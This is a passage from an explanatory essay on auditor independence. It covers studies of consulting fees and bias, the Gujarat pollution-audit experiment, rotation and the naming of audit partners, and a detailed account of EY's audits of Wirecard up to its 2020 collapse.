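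In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but thought it had moved their estimates by less than $1 million. They were biased whether they received a fixed fee, shared in the outcome or hoped for more work from their client, with no significant difference between these groups. In the next experiment, getting to know the client personally made no significant difference either.

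This result suggests that paying auditors differently may not cure the bias, because taking a side seems to have been enough to cause it. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents had also begun by arguing for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to do, and the bonus for accuracy was only $3 to $6.

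### Do consulting fees buy lenient audits?

Researchers couldn't study consulting fees properly until 2001, when the SEC began requiring American companies to publish them. Two well-known studies from 2002 reached different conclusions.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson examined about 3,000 companies. Companies were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts when non-audit work made up a larger share of what they paid their auditor. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accruals that a company's circumstances do not explain. Both can be signs that managers are adjusting reported profits.

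Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). They found no significant association between non-audit service fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail.

Both findings could be right. If a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, the omission is easy to see and shareholders are likely to sue. An auditor who lets a client raise its reported profit by a cent a share takes a much smaller risk. Auditors might therefore resist pressure to leave out warnings but still give in on accruals.

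The Frankel result may also have an innocent explanation. Fast-growing companies often buy more consulting and have unusual accruals, even when their auditors are strict. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew, 2003) adjusted further for company performance and found no systematic evidence that consulting fees had compromised auditors.

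The share of fees that comes from consulting is a poor measure of temptation. A small company that pays $100,000 for its audit and $100,000 for consulting has a share of 50%. Enron's share was about the same, but its consulting fees were $27 million. On DeAngelo's reasoning, the temptation depends on how much future profit the auditor or the partner would lose if the client left.

The evidence doesn't show that consulting generally corrupts audits, but it doesn't rule out serious harm in a few cases. These studies are also limited because companies choose how much consulting to buy. A better test would assign auditors and their pay at random. Researchers in India have run such a test, although not on company accounts.

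### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories and compare them with the rest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

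The old system had several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

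The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
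- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The comparison below covers all pollutants and is calculated from the study's regression estimates.

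| Share of readings within the legal limit | According to back-checks | According to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% |
| New system | 62% | 67% |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

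Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at factories under the new system. So the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's usual practice of reserving closures and power cuts for factories far above the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories in the old system affect the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

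### Which part worked, and would it work for accounts?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could simply keep a higher fee or return part of it to the factory. With back-checks but no random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

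The bonus came a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time.

The experiment shows that incentives can change what auditors report, but it does not settle the argument with the psychologists. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing so, and incentives that stop this deliberate lying might have less effect on an auditor who sincerely thinks a client's estimate is reasonable.

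Company accounts are also harder to back-check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but a second auditor might need months to assess a bank's bad loans and could honestly disagree with the first. PCAOB inspectors mostly read the first auditor's file instead of redoing the work. Gujarat's system was also unusually bad at the start, with some auditors selling reports for less than the tests cost, so there was more to improve.

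A regulator could recheck some items in a company's accounts, much as it could recheck a pollution reading. It could pick bank balances at random, contact the banks itself and compare their replies with the audit file. It could also send its own staff to count a sample of inventory. These checks would cost far less than repeating the audit, and an auditor who expected them would have a strong reason to obtain genuine confirmations.

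### Changing who hires the auditor, or for how long

Mandatory rotation of audit firms limits the future fees that a client can threaten to withdraw. In the earlier example, an auditor in the last permitted year has no future fees to lose, but one who has just finished the first year could still lose $1 million. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore therefore wanted fixed terms during which the company could not dismiss its auditor and after which it could not reappoint them. They also wanted to bar auditors from consulting for clients or taking jobs with them.

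Rotation has a cost because every new auditor has to learn the business. Gerakos and Syverson used companies' choices of auditor to estimate how much the companies would lose if they had to change audit firms. A ten-year limit would cost American listed companies $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year, and a four-year limit $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion. These companies paid a total of $11 billion in audit fees in 2010.

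These estimates measure only what companies would lose, and exclude any benefit to investors. A company may want to keep its auditor because the auditor understands the business or because the auditor is accommodating, and the method counts losing either advantage as a loss to the company. If part of the estimated loss comes from losing accommodating auditors, investors would benefit from that part.

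The PCAOB considered requiring companies to rotate auditors but dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress. The European Union has required rotation since 2016, normally after ten years, although member states may allow longer if the company invites competing bids or appoints joint auditors. Italy has had a rotation rule since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings in Italy was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because an auditor who must keep finding new clients benefits from being known as lenient.

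In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's work and sign one opinion. France requires this of companies that publish group accounts. Each firm has less money at stake and the other might expose its failures, but each may also assume that the other has checked the difficult parts. Denmark abolished its joint audit requirement in 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits there had cost more, with no detectable difference in quality. Joint audits also leave the conflict of interest in place, because the company chooses and pays both firms.

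Separating auditing from consulting only partly reduces an auditor's financial dependence on its client, since nearly half of what Enron paid Andersen was for the audit. The United States banned auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Britain's regulator went further and asked the Big Four to run their British audit practices separately from the rest of the firm by 2024, with audit partners' pay tied to the audit practice. EY planned to split its global business in two but gave up in 2023 after its partners could not agree.

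Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor, proposed a bigger change, in which a company would buy insurance that compensated shareholders for losses from misstated accounts, and the insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The insurer would want a strict audit because it would have to cover those losses, and a high premium would warn investors. But a fraud the size of Enron's could exceed any affordable cover, and an insurer might prefer contesting claims to paying for better audits. No stock market appears to have tried the scheme.

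Public authorities could also appoint auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired its own auditor in every market they knew of, but there are exceptions in the public sector. India's Comptroller and Auditor General appoints the auditors of government-owned companies, and a central body appoints them for most English local councils. Because these arrangements are for public bodies, they provide little evidence about how a regulator would choose auditors for thousands of private companies.

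There is a reasonable case for leaving companies some choice of auditor. A bank needs an auditor who understands banking, and its directors probably know better than a regulator which team does. Gerakos and Syverson estimate that losing one of the Big Four as an option would cost American companies $1.2 to $1.8 billion a year, not counting any rise in fees. Honest managers can also choose a strict auditor to show investors that they have nothing to hide, which they could not do if a regulator assigned auditors at random.

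These arguments support letting a company express a preference, but they don't show that it needs the power to dismiss an auditor who disagrees with it. A company could name three suitable firms and let a regulator pick one at random for a fixed term, at a fee the company could not change. The company would still get an auditor who knew its industry, but it could not influence the opinion by threatening dismissal. A firm might still be lenient to get onto the next company's list, so the regulator would also need to recheck some of its work.

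## Whether naming the partner who signs improves audits, from 2009

Regulators have also tried to make partners more careful without changing who pays them, by publishing the name of the partner who leads each audit. American audit reports normally carry only the firm's name. When an audit went wrong, investors had no easy way to find out which of the firm's thousands of partners had approved the accounts, or which other companies that partner audited.

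A partner whose name is public has a personal reputation to lose as well as a share in the firm's. If one client has to correct its accounts, the audit committees of the partner's other clients can find out and ask for a different partner. Publicity adds less to formal discipline, because the PCAOB could already punish partners individually and used their histories to help choose which audits to inspect.

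The large firms opposed the idea in the United States. They argued that inspections, lawsuits and their internal controls already gave partners strong reasons to be careful, and that a single name would wrongly suggest that an audit is one person's work.

### A signature or a separate form

The European Union's audit directive of 2006 requires an individual auditor to sign each report on the firm's behalf. The British rule took effect on 6 April 2008, according to *Partner industry specialization and audit pricing in the United Kingdom* (2019), and the first signed reports were for financial years ending in April 2009. A British partner signs the report in their own name, so every reader sees who was responsible.

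The PCAOB suggested the same for the United States in 2009. It thought that "the act of signing itself" might make partners feel more accountable, much as chief executives might when they certify their companies' accounts. Investors supported the idea and the firms objected. In 2011 the PCAOB proposed instead that the partner keep signing for the firm and that the report name the partner in a separate sentence. In 2015 it moved the name out of the report.

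Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which they file with the PCAOB for each audit report on a public company. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) explains the requirement. Each partner has a ten-digit number. Partners who change firms get a new number, but the new firm must also list the old ones so anyone can trace their earlier audits. The firm normally has 35 days to file after the audit report first appears in a company's SEC filing, and the PCAOB publishes the names in a searchable database. About 98% of annual meetings take place at least 35 days after the date of the audit report, so shareholders can usually look up the partner before they vote on the auditor.

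Investor groups called the form acceptable but second-best, because readers of the audit report have to know that the database exists and search it for the partner's name.

### The argument over personal liability

The PCAOB moved the partner's name to a separate form, Form AP, mainly because the firms were concerned about lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly issued securities can sue an accountant who has agreed to be named in the offering documents as having certified the accounts. Those documents usually include the audit report. If the report named the partner, the partner might have to give formal consent and could then become personally liable. Form AP should avoid this because it is not part of the offering documents. Commenters disagreed about whether the form would make partners easier to sue for securities fraud.

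The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the PCAOB to go ahead with the rule only if it was "liability neutral", and wanted it to expire after five years unless a review showed that it had worked. The SEC rejected both requests in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules to Require Disclosure* (2016). It found that the PCAOB had taken reasonable steps to limit any new liability.

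Audit firms warned that naming partners would frighten them into ordering unnecessary procedures and consultations, and that companies would pay for them. One PCAOB official, giving a personal view in a *Statement on Adoption of Rules to Require Disclosure of Engagement Partner*, questioned why the board should aim to protect partners. The official argued that the firms' objections assumed a partner should not be liable even for an audit reckless enough to meet the legal standard for fraud.

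The compromise made Form AP a weaker remedy than a signature. The PCAOB had designed the form to add as little legal risk as possible, so it was unlikely to change much if partners are careful mainly because they fear lawsuits.

### Why a comparison of before and after can mislead

The obvious way to test such a rule is to compare audits before and after it took effect. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they often estimate it from discretionary accruals, as the studies of consulting fees did. Large discretionary accruals, whether they raise or lower profit, suggest that the auditor may be too lenient.

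To estimate the effect of naming partners, researchers can compare companies covered by the rule with companies it did not affect, which economists call a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose that average discretionary accruals at the covered companies fell from 6% of assets in the year before a country started naming partners to 5% in the year after, while those at the other companies fell from 6% to 5.1%. The rule can then account for only 0.1 percentage points of the fall, and the rest had some other cause, such as a calmer economy. The comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers cannot check this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand.

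### Britain and the Netherlands

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied British companies before and after partners began to sign, and compared them with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe. Their results generally suggest that audits improved. Audit fees also rose significantly. In one comparison with a control group, discretionary accruals fell by about 4.1% of assets, a large effect.

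The timing makes this result hard to interpret. The first signed reports covered the financial crisis, and the foreign companies are a good control group only if the crisis affected their accounts in the same way. The Companies Act that required signatures also made it a crime for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly issue a misleading report. British auditors faced both changes at about the same time, so comparing them with foreign auditors cannot separate the effect of the signature from that of the threat of prosecution.

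Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, studied the Netherlands, where partners had not traditionally signed. Their control group was British companies, which did not yet have signed reports. They found no substantial change on several measures of quality, and calculated that their tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

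The difference between lawsuits in Britain and America does not explain why the British and Dutch studies disagree. Britain does not allow American-style class actions, so British partners may have had less to fear before 2009, and signatures might matter more where lawsuits are rare. But Blay and his colleagues chose Britain for comparison because its legal and accounting environment resembles the Dutch one, and Dutch partners also signed in their own names.

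### The United States

Chan Li, who co-wrote the British study, also co-wrote *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), one of the first studies of Form AP. It compared companies whose auditors signed between 31 January and 29 June 2017 with the same companies a year earlier. The sample ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure.

They then used two main control groups. The first was companies that had already identified their audit partner at the annual meeting and posted the recording or transcript online. The second was companies whose auditors signed in the seven months before the rule took effect.

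| | Before and after only | Compared with partners already public | Compared with reports signed just before the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | Fell | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Estimated risk of misstatement | Fell | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Suspected wrong opinions on internal controls | Rose | No significant difference | No significant difference |
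| Audit fees | Rose | Rose about 4% more | No significant difference |

The control groups suggest that much of the change would have happened without the rule. Someone who looked only at the first column might conclude that the rule had improved the accounts and made audits more expensive. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash made a comparison similar to the one in that column in 2018 and took the fall in accruals as support for the PCAOB's view.

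Cunningham and her colleagues tested nine measures of quality, and the only one that improved significantly against the control groups was how soon companies recognised bad news in their profits. This may be a real benefit, but if the nine tests were independent and the rule had no effect, there would be a 37% chance of at least one positive result at the usual 5% threshold. Accounting researchers also dispute whether this measure of quality works. Discretionary accruals fell at some companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, but other measures did not show the same pattern.

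Against the first control group, the study's results are compatible with anything from a fall in discretionary accruals of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%, so they cannot show that Form AP had no effect. The British estimate, a fall of 4.1%, is well outside this range. But even a fall of 1.9% would be $19 million for a company with $1 billion of assets, which many investors would care about.

Both control groups could also hide part of an effect. A name is harder to find in the transcript of an annual meeting than in a searchable database, so partners in the first group may also have felt some new pressure from Form AP. Partners in the second group knew that their names would appear on the form the following year, and may already have become more careful. The researchers looked for early changes of this kind and tried a third control group, of British companies, but their overall conclusion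 did not change.

The study covers only the first year. Corrections to published accounts are better evidence of a bad audit, but the study could not use them because companies announced them on average 786 days after the start of the misstated period. A partner's reputation may also take years to form.

Even if the American result is right, the data don't show why. Partners may already have been about as careful as publicity could make them, or a form that someone else files may have too little effect on how responsible they feel. A much better test would be an experiment in which some randomly chosen partners had to sign their own names, while the others would be named only on Form AP.

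### The experiment on signing at the top

The PCAOB's remark about "the act of signing itself" rests on the idea that signing makes people more honest, apart from any consequences. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), a well-known psychology paper, seemed to show that the effect depends on where people sign. The researchers paid 101 people for each number puzzle they said they had solved, and let them believe that nobody could check. Of those who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form, 37% overstated their score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

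The paper also described a trial with a car insurance company, covering 13,488 forms. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage meant a higher premium. The authors recommended moving the signature to the top, which would cost almost nothing.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, tested the result in five related experiments and found no effect. They then repeated the original puzzle experiment with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found no effect. The 2012 paper's five authors all took part in this work, including Max Bazerman, whose research on bias in auditors had made him sceptical of easy remedies. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance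 data, and a month later the journal retracted the 2012 paper (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

Even the original findings would have been little help to the PCAOB, because auditors sign at the end of their work and the paper claimed that signing at the end was no better than not signing at all. The failed replication does not prove that a partner's signature is useless, since a partner who signs publicly has a reputation at stake, unlike the laboratory participants. But anyone who claims that the act of signing makes auditors more honest needs other evidence.

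### Who uses a partner's record

Names can also help if investors and audit committees use them to avoid bad partners. They have some reason to, since the PCAOB has observed that audit quality varies between partners in the same firm, and studies in other countries have found that a partner's habits can carry over from one client to another.

In a 2018 experiment by Lambert, Luippold and Stefaniak, investors were less willing to invest in a company when its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. In real markets, however, early research found no unusual trading when firms filed Form AP, even when the form named a new partner. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that such findings led academics to doubt how informative the American disclosures are. Liu's *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial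 Analysts' Information Environment* (2017) found that analysts in Britain had better information after partners began to sign. Liu attributes this partly to better audits, so the improvement may have little to do with analysts looking up names.

A partner's record is also hard to interpret because most partners audit few public companies. Suppose a partner audits three of them for five years, and each audit by an average partner has a 5% chance of missing an error that the company later corrects. If the 15 audits are independent, an average partner has a 54% chance of at least one such failure. A partner who is twice as likely to miss an error still has a 21% chance of a clean record. A public sanction is stronger evidence against a partner, because a regulator has examined what the partner did.

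The name alone does not show why a partner has left an audit. When KPMG dismissed partners in 2017 for using leaked inspection lists, it did not publish their names. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that investors therefore could not tell whether a KPMG client had a new partner because of the scandal or routine rotation.

Form AP has given researchers a large new dataset, which makes it easier to find patterns of doubtful usefulness. George Mason University (2025) describes a study of 2,829 companies from 2016 to 2020, in which accounts audited by partners with uncommon first names showed up to 8.3% more "deviation" than those audited by partners with common ones. The pattern also appeared when a company changed from one kind of partner to the other, so differences between companies are a less likely explanation. The finding is still a correlation, and it would be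 unfair and probably foolish for an audit committee to choose partners by first name.

Naming partners could even make some audits worse. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye use a mathematical model in which a partner's public record helps other employers recognise talent. A firm that wants to keep a good partner may then assign that partner to clients where the talent is less visible, even if another client needs it more. The model is theoretical and does not show how often firms do this.

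## EY's audits of Wirecard, 2009 to 2020, and the response

EY became the auditor of the payments company Wirecard in 2009 and gave it clean opinions for nearly a decade. The partners who led the audits signed the opinions in their own names, as EU law requires. Wirecard was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. The Irish Times reports that it collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and most of its profit did not exist.

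### Profits that arrived without cash

When a customer pays a website by card, a payment service provider passes on the data. An acquirer, usually a bank, collects the money from the card network and pays it to the merchant after taking a fee. If the merchant never delivers and cannot refund the customer, the acquirer must do so. It therefore holds back some of the merchant's money as security. Wirecard was both a payment service provider and an acquirer, and it owned a bank.

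Wirecard also claimed to earn commissions from merchants whose payments it did not process. Some offered pornography, dating or gambling, and Wirecard could have lost its Visa licence by handling too many of them. Others were in countries where its bank was not licensed. Wirecard said it referred these merchants to partner companies, mainly Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Prosecutors say most of Wirecard's invented business ran through these three, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

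Much of what outsiders know about EY's work comes from Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), usually called the Wambach report. Martin Wambach and three colleagues wrote it for a German parliamentary inquiry after a month with EY's audit files. They calculated that in 2014 the partner business supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and three quarters of its profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). By 2016 the three partners accounted for €290 million, or 95%, of EBITDA, according to an internal spreadsheet that the Financial Times obtained, which left about €15 million from the rest of the group.

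Ten experienced EY auditors prepared or approved all or part of a March 2016 memorandum that described how this business worked. Under the contracts, a partner owed Wirecard its commission after six to nine months. In practice, the partner kept the money as security because Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses. For subscriptions and other prepaid services, the security was 33% of the past year's payments.

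If a partner's prepaid business grew from €300 million to €360 million in a year and Wirecard earned a 4% commission, the partner would owe Wirecard €14.4 million. But the required security would rise by €19.8 million, so Wirecard would receive nothing. At that commission, it would receive no cash in any year when the business grew by more than about 14%. Wirecard could therefore cite the security requirement to explain why its profits never reached its bank account.

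The security was also strangely large for a business with no losses. EY noted that Wirecard's management had identified no liability risks for 2014, and repeated the sentence unchanged in its working papers for each of the next four years.

Wirecard's accounting made the business look bigger. If merchants paid €5 in fees and the partner kept €2, Wirecard reported €5 of revenue and €2 of costs, rather than just the €3 commission it could expect to receive. This made revenue two thirds higher but left profit unchanged. EY agreed to this treatment because Wirecard supposedly controlled the merchant relationships and bore most of the risk. Wambach's team found that the evidence for this was largely statements by Wirecard's own management.

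The partners had no duty to keep Wirecard's money in separate accounts. According to EY's memorandum, Wirecard's board asked the partners' managers in meetings to confirm that the money had not been spent, but kept no formal record of those meetings. The board also kept an "ear to the market" for bad news about the partners.

### From the partner to the bank

Wirecard later claimed that the partners were paying the security to a trustee, who kept it in a bank in Singapore. An auditor could have tested each step with an external confirmation. Under ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and gets the reply directly. An auditor who doubts a reply must look for further evidence, and must reconsider the risk of fraud if they find the reply unreliable. If management refuses to let the auditor ask, the auditor must find out why and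 seek other evidence. Wambach's team judged EY by the German standards it worked under, which were based on similar principles.

| Claimed step | What EY had | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants took card payments through a partner | Screenshots from the partners' systems, minutes of quarterly meetings | Replies from merchants and from the banks that processed the cards |
| The partner owed Wirecard commission | The partner's own statements and its confirmation of the balance | Bank records of the partner paying |
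| The partner paid the trustee | The trustee's confirmation of the total balance | Bank statements showing each payment |
| A bank held the money for the trustee | For years, nothing directly from the bank in Singapore; for 2019, letters in the names of two Philippine banks | A reply from each bank's head office, through contact details EY had found itself |

EY obtained confirmations from the partners and the trustee, but these companies could only repeat what they claimed to owe or hold. The confirmations were weak evidence unless the companies were honest, which was part of what EY needed to test.

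KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, found that Wirecard changed the trust account balance in its books each quarter to match the figure in the trustee's letter, instead of booking individual payments. Because the balances were taken from the letters, the two could hardly have differed, and KPMG found no difference between them.

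For 2016 to 2018, KPMG used bank statements to trace €85 million from the partners to Wirecard's own bank. It had only the trustee's letters as evidence for about €1 billion that supposedly went to the trustee. Bank records therefore supported about 8% of the total.

The accounts in Singapore were supposedly in the trustee's name, so the bank might not have answered EY without the trustee's consent. But if the trustee had refused, EY would have had good reason to withhold a clean opinion. EY could also have asked Wirecard to move some of the money to its own bank in Germany, which would have tested whether the money existed without a confirmation letter.

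The trustee resigned in the last quarter of 2019, the quarter in which KPMG began its investigation, and stopped answering questions. It recommended a law firm in Asia as its successor. Wirecard gave KPMG no evidence that it had checked the reliability of either trustee. According to copies of bank statements that did not mention Wirecard, the new trustee opened four accounts at two banks with €1,000 in each, and each account received a large sum on 16 December.

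On 4 March 2020 a branch employee at one of the banks told KPMG's investigators that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. Within two weeks, letters to EY from both banks named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG compared the second bank's letters with the statements and found each balance €1,000 too low. Wirecard's side said the difference was the opening deposits, which belonged to the trustee. KPMG still would not vouch for the letters until it heard from the banks' responsible departments.

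Forgers had also faked written confirmations at McKesson & Robbins in the 1930s. The Wirecard investigators visited the supposed bank, which should be a better test, but speaking to someone at a branch falsely reassured them.

### The audit of the 2016 accounts

EY probably had its best chance to stop in the spring of 2017. Wirecard had recently bought Hermes, a group of Indian companies, from a fund that had owned them for only a few months. Wirecard had agreed to pay the fund another €110 million if Hermes met its profit targets.

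In early summer 2016, an EY audit partner in India reported a conversation with Hermes's finance chief. According to the tip, senior Wirecard managers secretly owned part of the fund, and Hermes was inventing sales to reach the targets, on instructions from Wirecard's head of accounting. The finance chief had also asked what "personal compensation" the EY partner would want for approving the sales. A second EY partner in India supported the account.

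On 8 September EY discussed the tip with Wirecard's management and supervisory boards. Burkhard Ley, the chief financial officer, offered to disclose his personal finances. Four days later he withdrew the offer, would not agree to interviews, and told EY that Wirecard's lawyers thought EY should not have gone directly to the supervisory board. The same day, Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic team to investigate, under the name Project Ring, so the investigators were now working for a client whose senior managers were under suspicion.

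For months, Wirecard did not produce reliable transaction data. *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, records that on 16 March 2017 EY told Wirecard it lacked adequate evidence for some revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 and might have to qualify its opinion. On 29 March EY repeated the threat, this time to the supervisory board as well, with a list of more than 20 open questions.

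The next day Ley said additional questions were "not feasible at the moment". On 2 April EY reviewed its risk rating for Wirecard and left it at "moderate". On 3 April it told Markus Braun, the chief executive, that the work was not where it should be. Braun offered more regular meetings so that EY could "sleep well". He attributed the tip mainly to a personal dislike between two people.

On 4 April the forensic team reported that it could not finish its work before the opinion was due. Rödl & Partner described how far the forensic team had got and what the audit team used instead.

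| Allegation | Forensic team on 4 April 2017 | What the audit team relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes invented sales | Found signs that someone had deliberately raised profit | Mostly explanations from discussions, including with Wirecard's board |
| Wirecard's head of accounting directed this | Pending, with no interviews or e-mail review | Statements from the board |
| Senior managers owned part of the seller | Pending | Written denials from the board and other managers, including the head of accounting |
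| Hermes's finance chief offered a bribe | Pending | The board's impression that the two men had quarrelled |

The forensic team found that Hermes had included interest and tax accounts when calculating its EBITDA, which by definition excludes both. Correcting this would have cut the extra payment to the fund by €13.6 million, but EY accepted Hermes's figure, partly because Indian accounting rules did not define EBITDA. EY's own projection of Hermes's revenue missed the reported figure by 46%, but EY filed it as evidence supporting that figure.

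EY was also worried about €55 million that other debtors owed Wirecard. By the end of the audit, the debtors had paid about €10 million and Wirecard had written off about €3 million. For the remaining €42 million, EY relied mainly on memos from Wirecard's board, some of which it had been reusing since 2014, and on PowerPoint presentations and screenshots from the debtors.

EY had told its audit team in planning slides that evidence from inside Wirecard counted for less than evidence from outsiders, and that the team should support management's statements with other evidence.

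On 5 April EY gave the group accounts an unqualified opinion. In its presentation to the supervisory board that day, EY still mentioned matters that management had not dealt with and that might lead to a qualified opinion or threaten the company's survival. According to a handwritten note of the meeting, the chairman was pleased with the clean opinion.

The Indian purchase was separate from the trust accounts, but EY accepted the same people's word on both. The tip raised doubts about those people's honesty, so EY should have asked for much better evidence about the cash.

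### From Project Ring to the refusal, 2018 to 2020

Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, wanted to end Project Ring in the autumn of 2017, and the board stopped it in 2018. EY's forensic team wrote that April that it had found transactions and connections that could support the allegations but neither confirmed nor refuted them. The team had still not been able to hold the interviews. EY's auditors recorded no findings that affected the accounts and gave the 2017 accounts a clean opinion too.

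From 30 January 2019 the Financial Times published a series of articles about false accounting at Wirecard's subsidiaries in Singapore. BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares. MarketBeat (2021) notes that the ban made the company's claim that speculators were manipulating its share price more credible. EY approved the 2018 accounts in April 2019. That month the Financial Times also reported that almost all of Wirecard's profit came from three obscure partners.

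In October the newspaper published internal documents that appeared to list 34 customers of the Dubai partner. It found that eight had closed before the payment dates, and 15 others said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard answered that the names were only labels for groups of merchants. KPMG, which Wirecard hired that month, later found that seven of the eight may have closed or stopped trading by 2017. Wirecard said it had kept old labels to save the effort of changing them, but could not show which merchants they covered from 2016 to 2018.

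Wirecard received KPMG's report in the early hours of 28 April 2020. KPMG could not determine whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard had sent some documents months late, nearly all of them as electronic copies, and the partners had not cooperated. KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. It had so far seen no serious reason to doubt that the records were genuine, but they came from Wirecard's own platform, and KPMG had not yet asked the merchants to confirm any of them.

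Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced later that morning that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Braun told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances, the NZ Herald reported. On 3 May, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that KPMG had verified the partner revenue to the standard of an annual audit, although KPMG had expressly given no such assurance.

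On 18 June Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain enough evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts and that there were signs of false confirmations, according to BTW Media. The two Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were fakes. Four days later Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, Wirecard's loan negotiations failed, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June. A Munich court later declared the 2017 and 2018 accounts void.

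### €1.7 billion or €1.9 billion?

The higher figure comes from Wirecard, and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, also used it in its review of how German authorities had supervised the company. Reports on the criminal trial in late 2026 put the missing money at €1.7 billion without explaining the difference. They may refer to a different date or leave out some accounts.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator has found no trace of any of the money, so the lower figure does not mean that €200 million has turned up. The €1 billion in KPMG's report refers to payments supposedly made to the trustee from 2016 to 2018, while the €1.9 billion was the balance that Wirecard claimed for the 2019 accounts.

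### Was the fraud too elaborate to detect?

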